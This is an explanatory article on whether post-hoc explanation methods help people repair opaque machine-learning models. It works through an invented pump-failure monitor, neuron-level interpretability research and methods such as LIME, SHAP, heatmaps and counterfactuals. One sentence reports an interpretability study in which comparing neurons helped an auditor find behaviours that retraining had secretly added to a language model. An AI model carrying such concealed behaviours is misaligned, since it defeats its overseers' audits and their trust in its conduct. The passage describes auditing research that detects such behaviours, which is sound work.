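# Can Opaque Machine-Learning Models Be Explained Well Enough to Be Repaired?

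## What does it mean to repair a machine-learning model, and who has to do it?

Machine learning produces software from examples instead of written rules. To make a conventional program warn of a failing pump, a programmer writes a rule, such as raising an alarm if the bearing goes above 80°C. With machine learning, the programmer collects past readings from many pumps, notes which pumps later failed, and runs a procedure that searches for a calculation that links the readings to the failures. The result is a model, which takes in numbers such as sensor readings and puts out another number, often a probability. Factories use models like this to predict breakdowns, inspect products and propose machine settings.

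The numbers that the procedure adjusts are called the model's parameters, and adjusting them is called training. For a neural network, the computer usually starts with arbitrary parameters, compares the outputs with the recorded outcomes, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody chooses the final values, which reflect whatever regularities the examples contained, including accidental ones.

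A deployed model runs on live data, and people or machines act on its outputs. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) describes deployment as putting the model on the hardware where it will run and validating it again under production conditions. Monitoring and maintenance follow, because the plant keeps changing while the model's parameters usually stay fixed after training.

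A person who maintains a conventional program can read its code, but neural networks, support vector machines and random forests combine too many numbers for anyone to follow, so engineers call them opaque. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of why a trained model gave a certain output. The most common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Whether these explanations help a repairer, meaning anyone who must restore or adjust the behaviour of a deployed system, depends on what repair involves.

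### A pump monitor and four ways for it to be wrong

In this invented example, a waterworks runs forty pumps of the same design. Sensors on each pump measure vibration and bearing temperature, and a model uses the readings to estimate the probability that the bearing will fail within a month. An alarm appears in the control room if the probability is 50% or higher. A developer trained the model on five years of readings and maintenance records.

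A simple stand-in for the opaque model can illustrate what parameters do. It computes a score, s = 1 × v + 0.2 × T − 18, where v is the vibration in millimetres per second and T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and converts the score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its three parameters are 1, 0.2 and −18. A pump at 3 mm/s and 70°C scores −1, which gives a probability of 27% and no alarm. At 75°C the score is 0, the probability is 50%, and the alarm sounds. It is easy to see why, since each extra degree adds 0.2 to the score. In a neural network doing the same job, the effect of one degree may depend on the vibration and on thousands of parameters.

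One morning the monitor reports 75°C and 50% for pump 12. A technician opens the pump and finds a sound bearing. What went wrong?

Perhaps the temperature sensor reads 5°C high. The bearing is really at 70°C, and the model has responded correctly to a wrong reading. The repair is to recalibrate or replace the sensor and leave the model unchanged. If a developer retrained the model on this pump's readings, it would learn to discount 5°C and could then miss a failure once someone fitted an accurate sensor. Such faults are routine. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) lists cable and sensor faults as repetitive cases that software could handle, so that analysts can concentrate on worn components.

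The training records may also have wrong labels. Suppose the developer counted every job that used a new bearing as a bearing failure, although technicians had changed some bearings as a precaution. The model would then have learned to classify warm, healthy pumps as failing. This mistake is easy to make because, according to *Plant Memory* (2026), a typical export from maintenance software shows which parts went to which job and what they cost, but rarely why the equipment failed or what fixed it. The reason, if recorded at all, may be in a 40-character text field. The repair is to correct the labels, probably by asking the technicians, and then retrain the model.

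A third possibility is a spurious cue, an input pattern that went with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Suppose most of the pumps that failed stood beside a compressor. Its hum reached their vibration sensors without harming the bearings, but the model learned to treat the hum as a sign of failure, and a compressor has just been put beside pump 12. Testing the model on other records from the same five years would not reveal the problem, because the hum goes with failure there too. Decker and colleagues note that data scientists who look only at performance metrics can miss such correlations, and that a domain expert looking at an explanation might spot them. The developer can filter the hum out of the signal, or add records of healthy pumps with the hum and failed pumps without it, and retrain the model.

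Finally, pump 12 may be a new design whose bearings normally run at 75°C. The training data contain no such pump, so the model is extrapolating from the old design. This is drift, a change after training that makes what the model learned out of date. The repair is to collect and label readings from the new design and retrain the model. Until then, the plant should take the monitor off those pumps or have someone check every alarm. Engineers at the chipmaker Infineon raised the same worry with Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, and wanted a system to recognise maintenance work, process changes and new products.

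The bad sensor is a machine fault, a defect in the physical equipment that a model monitors or controls, even though the pump itself is sound. The wrong labels, the hum and the new design all produce model faults, which are defects in the model's learned behaviour. An explanation can help with one kind of repair and be useless for the other. "High temperature at the bearing" sends the technician to the right place if the bearing is failing, but to a sound part if the alarm is false. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) lists ways explanations might help maintenance staff: finding the affected component, judging how serious the deviation is, choosing among repair plans, and establishing the cause so that designers can remove it. These uses all concern the machine, whereas most research on explanation, by the paper's account, has aimed to win users'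 trust or debug the model.

### The four steps of repair

Maintenance engineers have a standard account of repair that applies fairly well to models. In the International Electrotechnical Commission's maintenance vocabulary, *repair time* (2024) covers the time for locating a fault, diagnosing it, correcting it and checking that the equipment works. Repairing a model can be divided into four steps: noticing a failure, locating its cause, changing something, and checking the result. This list combines locating and diagnosing, and it adds noticing because a model can be wrong for months while it appears to run normally.

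To notice a failure, the repairer must know what the right output would have been. A missed bearing failure becomes obvious when the pump seizes. A false alarm is easier to overlook. A technician who replaces the bearing because of the alarm and throws the old one away never learns that it was sound, and the job is recorded as a real failure for use in the next round of training. Many plants may not be checking for errors at all. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites survey evidence that most models in production go unmonitored. The people Decker and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what to monitor: some chose the model, some its data, and some only a business figure such as throughput.

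Locating the cause means finding the faulty item at a level where somebody can act on it. The IEC's *fault localization* (2015) uses the term "appropriate indenture level" for the right level in the hierarchy of parts. If a steel ball inside a pump's bearing is scratched, that level is the bearing, which a technician can replace. A trained model has no obvious replaceable part. The error may enter through a sensor, a label, the selection of training examples or the choice of inputs, and the repairer has to know which. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car that heads for the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel, but Herrmann argues that the driver should also know whether a camera is dirty or the software is misreading a good picture.

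At the third step, the repairer must know which available change would remove the cause. Raising the alarm threshold from 50% to 60% would stop pump 12's alarm in all four cases, but it would leave the cause in place and delay genuine warnings on the other thirty-nine pumps. The alternatives include correcting an input, retraining the model, and changing chosen parameters directly.

The IEC (2015) defines *function checkout*, the check that follows a repair, as verifying that the correction succeeded "without inducing new faults". For a model, ruling out new faults is the harder part, since a change meant for pump 12 can have side effects, such as a new error on a pump that the model used to judge correctly. Herrmann describes a plant operator who raises the tolerated level of pressure fluctuation in a pump monitor, then checks whether the new setting would still have produced the warning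 in old cases where it was right. The operator can do this only if somebody has kept those cases and their outcomes.

### Who the repairers are

Decker and colleagues put the question of responsibility to practitioners in 36 interviews at Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. The answers conflicted. Some named operators, service technicians or automation engineers, or expected a new occupation to appear. Others thought the work impossible without deep knowledge of machine learning, which would hand it back to data scientists. At the invented waterworks, access might divide like this:

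| Repairer | Can reach | Usually cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Pumps, sensors, wiring, entries in the maintenance record | Training data, parameters |
| Control-room operator | The alarm list; can accept, override or pass on an alarm | Sensors, training data, parameters |
| Process engineer | Operating limits, alarm thresholds, the history of changes to the plant | Parameters |
| Developer | Code, training data, parameters | The pumps, and first-hand knowledge of what happened to them |
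| Outside vendor | Code and parameters of the product it sold | The plant's own records, unless the plant shares them |

This division makes the wrong labels awkward to correct. The technician knows that the old bearing was sound, but only the developer or the vendor can put that knowledge into the model.

What each group needs from an explanation depends largely on its job. Control-room staff work under time pressure and often pass problems on. In the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator's control room, operators respond to alarms and refer equipment problems to technicians, who diagnose them. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, asked about needs at REHAU, a plastics manufacturer that was planning an assistant to recommend machine settings.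 They heard that operators want two or three sentences on request, without graphs or formulae. Process engineers want to examine every decision that went wrong and the model as a whole, which for one extrusion task meant a model of at most 15 to 20 rules. Data scientists want everything, including statistics that reveal drifting sensors. However, the main study had only four interviewees. Two had been operators earlier in their careers, but none was working as one at the time, so the account of what operators want is second-hand.

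Mević and Krivić found a similar split among engineers. Those who keep production running asked what was wrong at that moment and where to look, while those who develop new processes asked how the model reaches its output and how certain that output is. Nobody asked for feature attributions. This evidence is also thin, since it comes from four interviews of about fifteen minutes with people who hardly used AI in their daily work, and the questions did not include a sample explanation to judge. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from the literature, that the outputs of SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, make sense to data scientists but rarely show a factory operator what to do.

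Developers, too, want more than attributions. In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) drafted a scheme of what a data scientist needs to maintain a model and showed it to twelve practitioners at Siemens, seven of whom had done such maintenance. Much like a troubleshooting chart in a service manual, the scheme went from the symptom to a ranked list of root causes and then to a ranked list of remedies, with figures from past cases and from trials in a production-like setting. The practitioners asked for additions, including real-world data proving that the symptom exists and information about changes in the surrounding plant.

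Job titles are only a rough guide to what explanation a person needs. In the worker interviews reported in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), the same explanation could slow down an expert and give a trainee too little information.

### When is a model explainable enough?

A model is explainable enough to repair when the person responsible can choose a correct change and predict its effect. Herrmann sets nearly the same condition for intervening in an automated system, requiring that people can tell whether an intervention is possible and useful, where to apply it, and what it will do. Pashami and colleagues quote an older definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result. Repair requires somewhat more, because the person has to predict the result after a change.

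Suppose the technician at pump 12 reads that temperature contributed most to the alarm. The statement may be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, but it is equally consistent with a bad sensor, wrong labels and a new pump design. If she measures the bearing with a thermometer and finds 70°C, she can choose to recalibrate the sensor and predict that the alarm will clear. If she finds 75°C, the sensor is fine, but she can't tell from the explanation which of the remaining causes is responsible, so she should call the developer. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) sets about the same standard for operators, who need to apply established limits and recognise when an observation calls for a specialist.

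The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* reprints the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for designers of industrial systems. The scale measures whether people feel informed by having them rate how far they agree with nine statements, for instance that the explanation was useful or had the right amount of detail. The technician could agree with all nine and still replace a bearing that wasn't faulty.

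Trust is also a poor substitute. Herrmann, following earlier work, calls trust well calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. A control-room operator can have well-calibrated trust in the pump monitor without knowing how to repair it, while the developer who trusts it least may know which records to correct. *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* (2023), a study of people who supervise several AI systems in manufacturing, treats trustworthiness, understandability, actionability and the efficacy of the action as separate qualities. The last two come closest to what a repairer needs.

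People can also make the correct choice by luck. If technicians always check the sensor first, they will be right about a bad sensor even without an explanation. A fair trial would therefore give people several faults that produce the same alarm, and compare those who see an explanation with those who don't.

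## Why can neural networks, support vector machines and random forests not be read like a program?

A repairer can find the alarm rule in a conventional program and see which number to change. A repairer who has a trained model's file can also see every parameter, and the arithmetic is mostly addition, multiplication and comparison. But the repairer usually can't tell from a single parameter how it affects the output. The reasons differ among random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, and a small version of each, built for the invented pump monitor, shows them.

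### Random forests

A random forest consists of decision trees, and a decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules that a training procedure derives from data. One tree in the pump monitor might first check whether the temperature is above 73°C and, if it is, whether the vibration is above 2.5 mm/s. A reading above both thresholds reaches an end point, or leaf. The leaf holds a number, say 0.7, because 70% of the training pumps that reached it went on to fail. Pump 12, at 75°C and 3 mm/s, would reach this leaf, and a technician could follow the rules that led there and disagree with them.

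Training gives each tree in a forest a different random sample of the records, and usually a random subset of the inputs to choose from at each comparison, so the trees differ. The forest runs the reading through every tree and averages the values at the leaves it reaches. If three trees give pump 12 the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the probability is 50% and the alarm sounds. The average is usually more accurate than a single tree because the trees' errors partly cancel.

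Now suppose the forest has 300 trees with 200 leaves each. Every leaf is one rule, made up of the comparisons that lead to it, so the forest contains 300 × 200 = 60,000 rules. At ten seconds a rule, reading them would take about 167 hours. A single alarm involves only one leaf per tree, or 300 rules, but if the trees are evenly balanced, each rule has seven or eight comparisons, or about 2,300 in all. A technician who read them all would still lack a reason for the alarm, because some trees place pump 12 in a high leaf for its temperature, others for its vibration, and others place it in a low leaf. No tree determines the result on its own, and changing one leaf by 0.3 would move the average by 0.001.

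### Support vector machines

A support vector machine keeps some of the training cases and compares each new case with them. Its output is

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b

Here x is the new reading and x_i is the i-th stored training case. The label y_i is +1 if that pump failed and −1 if it stayed sound. Training sets the constant b and gives each case a non-negative weight α_i. K is the kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. Σ adds up the terms for all stored cases, and a result above zero means an alarm. Cases with a weight of zero drop out of the sum. The remaining cases, called support vectors, lie close to the border between failed and sound pumps, or on the wrong side of it.

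A common choice of kernel is K = e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two cases. The score is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let a difference of 1 mm/s or of 5°C count as one unit of distance, and suppose training produced three support vectors:

| Stored pump | Reading | Outcome | α | Similarity to pump 12 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 mm/s, 80°C | Failed | 0.68 | 0.37 | +0.25 |
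| B | 3 mm/s, 70°C | Sound | 1.37 | 0.37 | −0.50 |
| C | 5 mm/s, 70°C | Failed | 0.68 | 0.007 | +0.005 |

With b = 0.34 the total is about 0.09, so the alarm goes off. Pump 12 is equally similar to the failed pump A and the sound pump B, but B has twice the weight. The alarm depends on b, which doesn't represent any pump. A person can work this out with three stored cases, but a monitor trained on five years of records might keep hundreds or thousands, each contributing a little for or against an alarm.

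Similarity also has an unusual meaning here, because the kernel compares cases in a transformed space. A simpler kernel is K(x, z) = (x·z)², where x·z means multiplying the matching inputs of two cases and adding the results. If the inputs are vibration v and temperature T, using this kernel is equivalent to replacing them with v², T² and √2 × vT, then looking for a flat border between failed and sound pumps. An engineer could still make sense of these three new inputs, but the kernel e^(−d²) corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, so nobody can list all its weights.

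The difficulty disappears if the kernel is x·z, because the stored cases then combine into one weight per input, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, and the output becomes f(x) = w·x + b. The earlier pump score, 1 × v + 0.2 × T − 18, has this linear form, so the repairer can read the effect of one degree from the weight on T without looking at the stored cases.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function, often one that turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without this function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

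Two units are enough to show the problem. Let t be the number of degrees above 70°C and v the vibration in mm/s:

h₁ = max(0, t + v − 5)

h₂ = max(0, t − v)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The formula that turned the earlier score into a probability turns s into one too. For pump 12, t is 5 and v is 3, so h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and s = 0, which gives 50% and an alarm. The weight on temperature in h₁ is 1. It ought to be possible to say what this weight does, but the effect of one more degree depends on the pump:

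| Vibration | Temperature | Units above zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm/s | 75°C to 76°C | h₁ | 7 to 8 |
| 3 mm/s | 75°C to 76°C | h₁ and h₂ | 0 to 0 |
| 1 mm/s | 72°C to 73°C | h₂ | −2 to −3 |
| 3 mm/s | 70°C to 71°C | Neither | −1 to −1 |

The weight is 1 throughout, but the extra degree raises the first pump's score and lowers the third's. In the second row, the two units cancel out, and in the last row, both are off.

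Even the size of the weight is arbitrary. If a developer multiplies everything inside h₁ by 10 and divides h₁ by 10 in the score, the weight on temperature becomes 10 and every output stays the same. The units can also swap places without changing the output. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that a layer of ten units has more than 3.5 million equivalent orderings, which makes it hard even to tell whether two networks have learned the same function.

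A patient reader can still fully understand this network, because the table covers every combination of units that are on or off. A network with twenty units and enough inputs can have over a million combinations.

### Where the opacity comes from

Søgaard's paper examines which property of deep networks, meaning networks with many layers, makes them opaque, and it distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, an input leads to its output. It is training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. For pump 12, inference-opacity means experts can't tell what about the reading set off the alarm, and training-opacity means they can't tell which old maintenance records made the model respond that way.

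To test a property, Søgaard takes a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, and adds the property to it. If the model becomes unreadable, the property is sufficient for opacity. The results for five suspects were:

| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculation with continuous values | No | No |
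| Non-linearity | Output is more than a weighted sum | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches in sequence | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

No one can follow a decision tree with thousands of nested comparisons, even though each comparison is simple. But people can easily read a small tree, which is also non-linear, or a rule about height and age, which uses continuous values. Søgaard compares internal quantities to mass, which is shorthand for volume times density and doesn't make a rule harder to follow.

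A network's parameters don't contain its training history. A network could in principle start, by chance, with exactly the parameters that another reached after long training, even though only one of them would have been trained. Even a network with two parameters is therefore training-opaque if nobody recorded the order in which it saw the data.

Deep networks have all these properties at once, and the combination might make them opaque even if no single property does. Søgaard answers that some deep networks lack one or another of these properties and are still opaque, and that there is no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque. He admits that this doesn't prove that size is the only source of opacity.

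For repair, though, size alone seems to be less of an obstacle than Søgaard makes it out to be. Nobody can hold a linear model with a million weights in mind, but a technician who wants to know the effect of temperature needs to look at only one weight. The philosopher John Zerilli, whom Søgaard criticises, calls such a model intelligible but not fathomable, because people can inspect it part by part but not all at once. Søgaard fairly objects that Zerilli's criterion, linearity, would make some trivially simple non-linear rules unintelligible, but a repairer still wants to be able to read parts separately. In the forest, the kernel machine and the network, the effect of a one-degree change depends on the other inputs, so a technician can't learn it from one part alone, and the models are too large to read as a whole.

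It is therefore hard to judge how readable a particular model is from the name of its method. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of transparency: a person can work through the model in their head, explain each of its parts, or at least understand the procedure that leads to the output. They place random forests, support vector machines and multi-layer networks outside all three. This classification is too coarse, because a support vector machine's procedure is not much harder to understand than that of the nearest-neighbour method, which they count as transparent at the procedural level because it finds the most similar stored case and copies its class. Søgaard, by contrast, counts small random forests as readable.

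### Which kinds of opacity an explanation can remove

When people in a plant call a model a black box, they may mean that it is too big to read, that its internal quantities don't match any human concept, that nobody kept its training history, or that the vendor won't let them see it. An explanation helps with some of these problems much more than others.

Size is the most promising target, because an explanation can summarise. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page, which means leaving out more. A shorter account of a model is likewise less faithful to it, and developers can measure both the length of the account and how far it departs from the model. A reduced version can still be too long or too unreliable to help. Some pruning methods remove 95% of a model's parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000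 of a million. Saliency maps, which give each part of an input a single score, are short enough to read, but Søgaard cites research that found existing ones unreliable. A summary may also leave out the part of the model that contains the fault a developer wants to repair.

A lack of human concepts is harder to remedy. A developer can find out by experiment that a unit in the pump network reacts to the hum of the compressor, and name the unit accordingly. But if it reacts to a mixture of vibration and temperature that engineers have no word for, she can describe it only by examples. Søgaard doesn't think that nameless quantities make a model opaque by themselves, but they make a large model harder to summarise in words.

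Explaining a model's finished parameters cannot recover a missing training history, so someone has to have kept the data, the random starting values and the order of the batches. The three kinds of model differ in how much they help a developer find the wrong labels in the pump records. The value in a forest's leaf is a share of training cases, so a developer who has the records and the trees can list the cases in that leaf and ask the technicians which bearings they replaced as a precaution. A support vector machine stores the influential cases themselves. A neural network stores neither these shares nor the cases. Researchers have methods for estimating which training cases influenced an output, but Søgaard calls them generally unreliable, partly because two networks that start from different random parameters respond to different cases even when they see the same data in the same order.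 However, the developer doesn't need the whole training history to correct a label.

Trade secrecy can hide a model regardless of how it computes. The pump score with three parameters is as readable as a model can be, but the waterworks cannot inspect it if the vendor keeps it on its own server. An engineer at the plant could work out the three parameters by feeding in readings and watching the outputs. This is much harder with a large model, and it does not reveal the training records. In those cases, access depends on the contract, the law or the vendor's goodwill.

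### Readable neurons in language models

Until recently, most researchers believed that individual neurons in large networks did not correspond to human concepts. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image model Inception v1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead.

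In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these outputs have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, with 2–4% not yet understood. Where a neuron seems to have unrelated jobs, he often found that they had developed from a single one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns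 that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a related model. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

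In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

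Such neurons can apparently explain a whole behaviour, if it is a narrow one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are". They ranked the neurons by influence, left the top ones working as usual and fixed the rest at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. This is a stronger test than labelling because it checks whether the chosen neurons produce the behaviour. Labels alone can mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several explanation methods produce plausible accounts even of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

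Size generally remains a barrier. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, a person would have about 286,000 labels to read for one token. A developer can know what most of the parts do and still be unable to say how they work together, which may be why estimates of progress differ so widely. *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood.

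The findings mainly help a developer who repairs language models to locate the cause of a fault. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in retrained models with those in the originals, and found that this helped an auditor discover behaviours that the retraining had secretly added. But in their companion study, making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a developer who wants to correct a fact shouldn't expect to find one neuron that holds it. All of this work also requires access to the model's parameters. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

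None of these studies looked at a model that monitors machinery. Many neurons in language models correspond to things people have words for, perhaps because the models learn from text that people wrote, and neurons in a model trained on vibration data might be harder to label. If the pump network did have a unit that a developer could label "compressor hum", she would see it fire for pump 12 and have good reason to suspect a spurious cue. But the labels would not help her discover that the temperature sensor was reading 5°C high, because the unit for high temperature would be responding correctly to the number it received.

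## What do explanation methods tell a repairer?

Studying individual neurons requires access to a model's parameters and a lot of a developer's time. Most post-hoc explanation methods need less, because they run the trained model on altered inputs and build an explanation from how its outputs change. They therefore work on forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Depending on the method, a repairer can learn which readings an alarm depended on, what would have cleared it, which rules the model roughly follows, or which training records shaped its response.

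### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a model near a single case with a weighted sum that a person can read. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, set out the procedure. For pump 12 it would go like this:

1. Make many copies of the pump's reading and add a little random noise to the vibration and temperature in each.
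2. Run the monitor on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, e^(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the real reading and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, counting the closest copies most. The coefficients for vibration and temperature are the explanation.

The result can depend heavily on σ. At 3 mm/s, the score of the two-unit network from the previous section is −1 up to 72°C, climbs to 0 at 73°C and stays there. Copies of pump 12 at 74, 75 and 76°C all score 0, so the line through them is flat and temperature appears to have no influence. Copies at 70, 75 and 80°C score −1, 0 and 0, and the best line through them, counting all three equally, rises by 0.1 per degree. This line also gives pump 12 a score of −0.33, which would mean no alarm, although the network raised one.

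A repairer can use LIME to find out how the output responds to changes near the case. She needs to know how near, but the bar chart LIME software usually draws doesn't make this obvious.

### Dividing the credit between readings

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

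Suppose the monitor gives pump 7 a failure probability of 0.90. To see what the model would do without the vibration reading, a program can't just leave it out, because the model needs a number for every input. It keeps pump 7's temperature, fills in vibration readings from other pumps, and averages the outputs. Say the results are 0.10 with neither reading known, 0.30 with vibration only, 0.50 with temperature only, and 0.90 with both. How much a reading adds depends on which one comes first, so the Shapley rule averages over the orders:

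| Order | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Vibration gets 0.30 and temperature 0.50, which add up to the 0.80 rise above the average output. On their own, the readings add 0.20 and 0.40. The other 0.20 appears when both are high, and the rule splits it equally between them, so the attribution doesn't show that the combination mattered.

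Taking away the temperature reading lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.30, a fall of 0.60, so reading the 0.50 as the effect of removing the heat is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list a similar misreading from published work, that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution.

Now suppose pump 7's temperature sensor reads 85°C. The bearing may be at 85°C, or it may be at 70°C with the sensor reading 15°C high. The model receives the same number either way, so all four outputs in the calculation are the same, as are the attributions of 0.30 to vibration and 0.50 to temperature. Yet the repairer would need to work on the bearing in the first case and replace the sensor in the second. A more exact Shapley calculation wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the difference between them lies outside the model.

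With more inputs, the attribution of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs without i, |S| is the size of that set, and v is the average output when the model has only those inputs. The factorials give each set the share of orders in which it comes just before i. Two inputs need four averages, but twenty need over a million. A version called KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the sets and estimates the rest. For forests and other tree models, TreeSHAP gets exact values by following the branches. Its work grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every input.

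### Heatmaps for images and signals

A photograph or a vibration recording has thousands of inputs, so developers usually show the scores as colours. The simplest heatmap, a saliency map, uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. At pump 12 the gradient for temperature is zero, for the same reason the narrow LIME line was flat. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Between 70°C and 75°C the network's score rises by 1, and the method attributes the whole rise to temperature. With 74°C as the reference, though, it attributes nothing to temperature. Sarpong and Commey cite work on a single model and input in which switching the reference from zero to the average changed the sign of most scores.

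Occlusion, which needs no gradients, blanks out one patch of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. Some developers also display attention weights, the numbers a transformer network uses to combine information from different positions.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared these heatmaps on models that predict how many more cycles a jet engine will run before it fails. The inputs were sensor readings over 30 cycles from a NASA simulation. Erasing the 20% of readings that each heatmap scored highest changed the predicted life by about 35 cycles for Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but only 13 for attention. The researchers recommend against using attention to identify which sensor matters. It could not do this in their set-up because it gave every sensor the same score at a given moment. The attention weights also came from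 a different network, which may explain part of the gap.

Erasing inputs is a common test of whether a heatmap is faithful, but erasing them at random can lower a model's score even more. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model that looks for security holes in program code. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by either a saliency map or Integrated Gradients cut the model's score by 72%, while deleting 20% at random cut it by 88%. The damaged code probably looked unlike anything in the training data, so the score could collapse whichever words were missing. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare their heatmaps with random deletion, so their 35 cycles are hard to interpret.

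He and colleagues propose planting a known cue instead. They train a model to react to an artificial mark, save copies as it learns, and check whether the heatmap shifts towards the mark as the reaction grows. In their illustration, the shift tracked the reaction almost perfectly for saliency maps (a correlation of 0.98) and less closely for LIME (0.61). The developer of the pump monitor could run the same test with an artificial hum before relying on a heatmap to find a real one.

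### What would have cleared the alarm?

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output. For pump 12, the two-unit network would have raised no alarm if the temperature had read just under 73°C or the vibration just under 3 mm/s. If the technician knows that these temperature sensors can be off by 5°C, she can see that a sensor error could have caused the alarm, and she should check the sensor before opening the pump.

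One output usually has many counterfactuals. *Explainability*, a 2024 textbook chapter, describes searches that favour the smallest change or the fewest changed inputs, or that change only inputs the user can alter. The last restriction matters in a plant, but it isn't enough to ensure a repair. The technician could clear the alarm by blowing cold air on the temperature sensor, which would repair neither the bearing nor the model.

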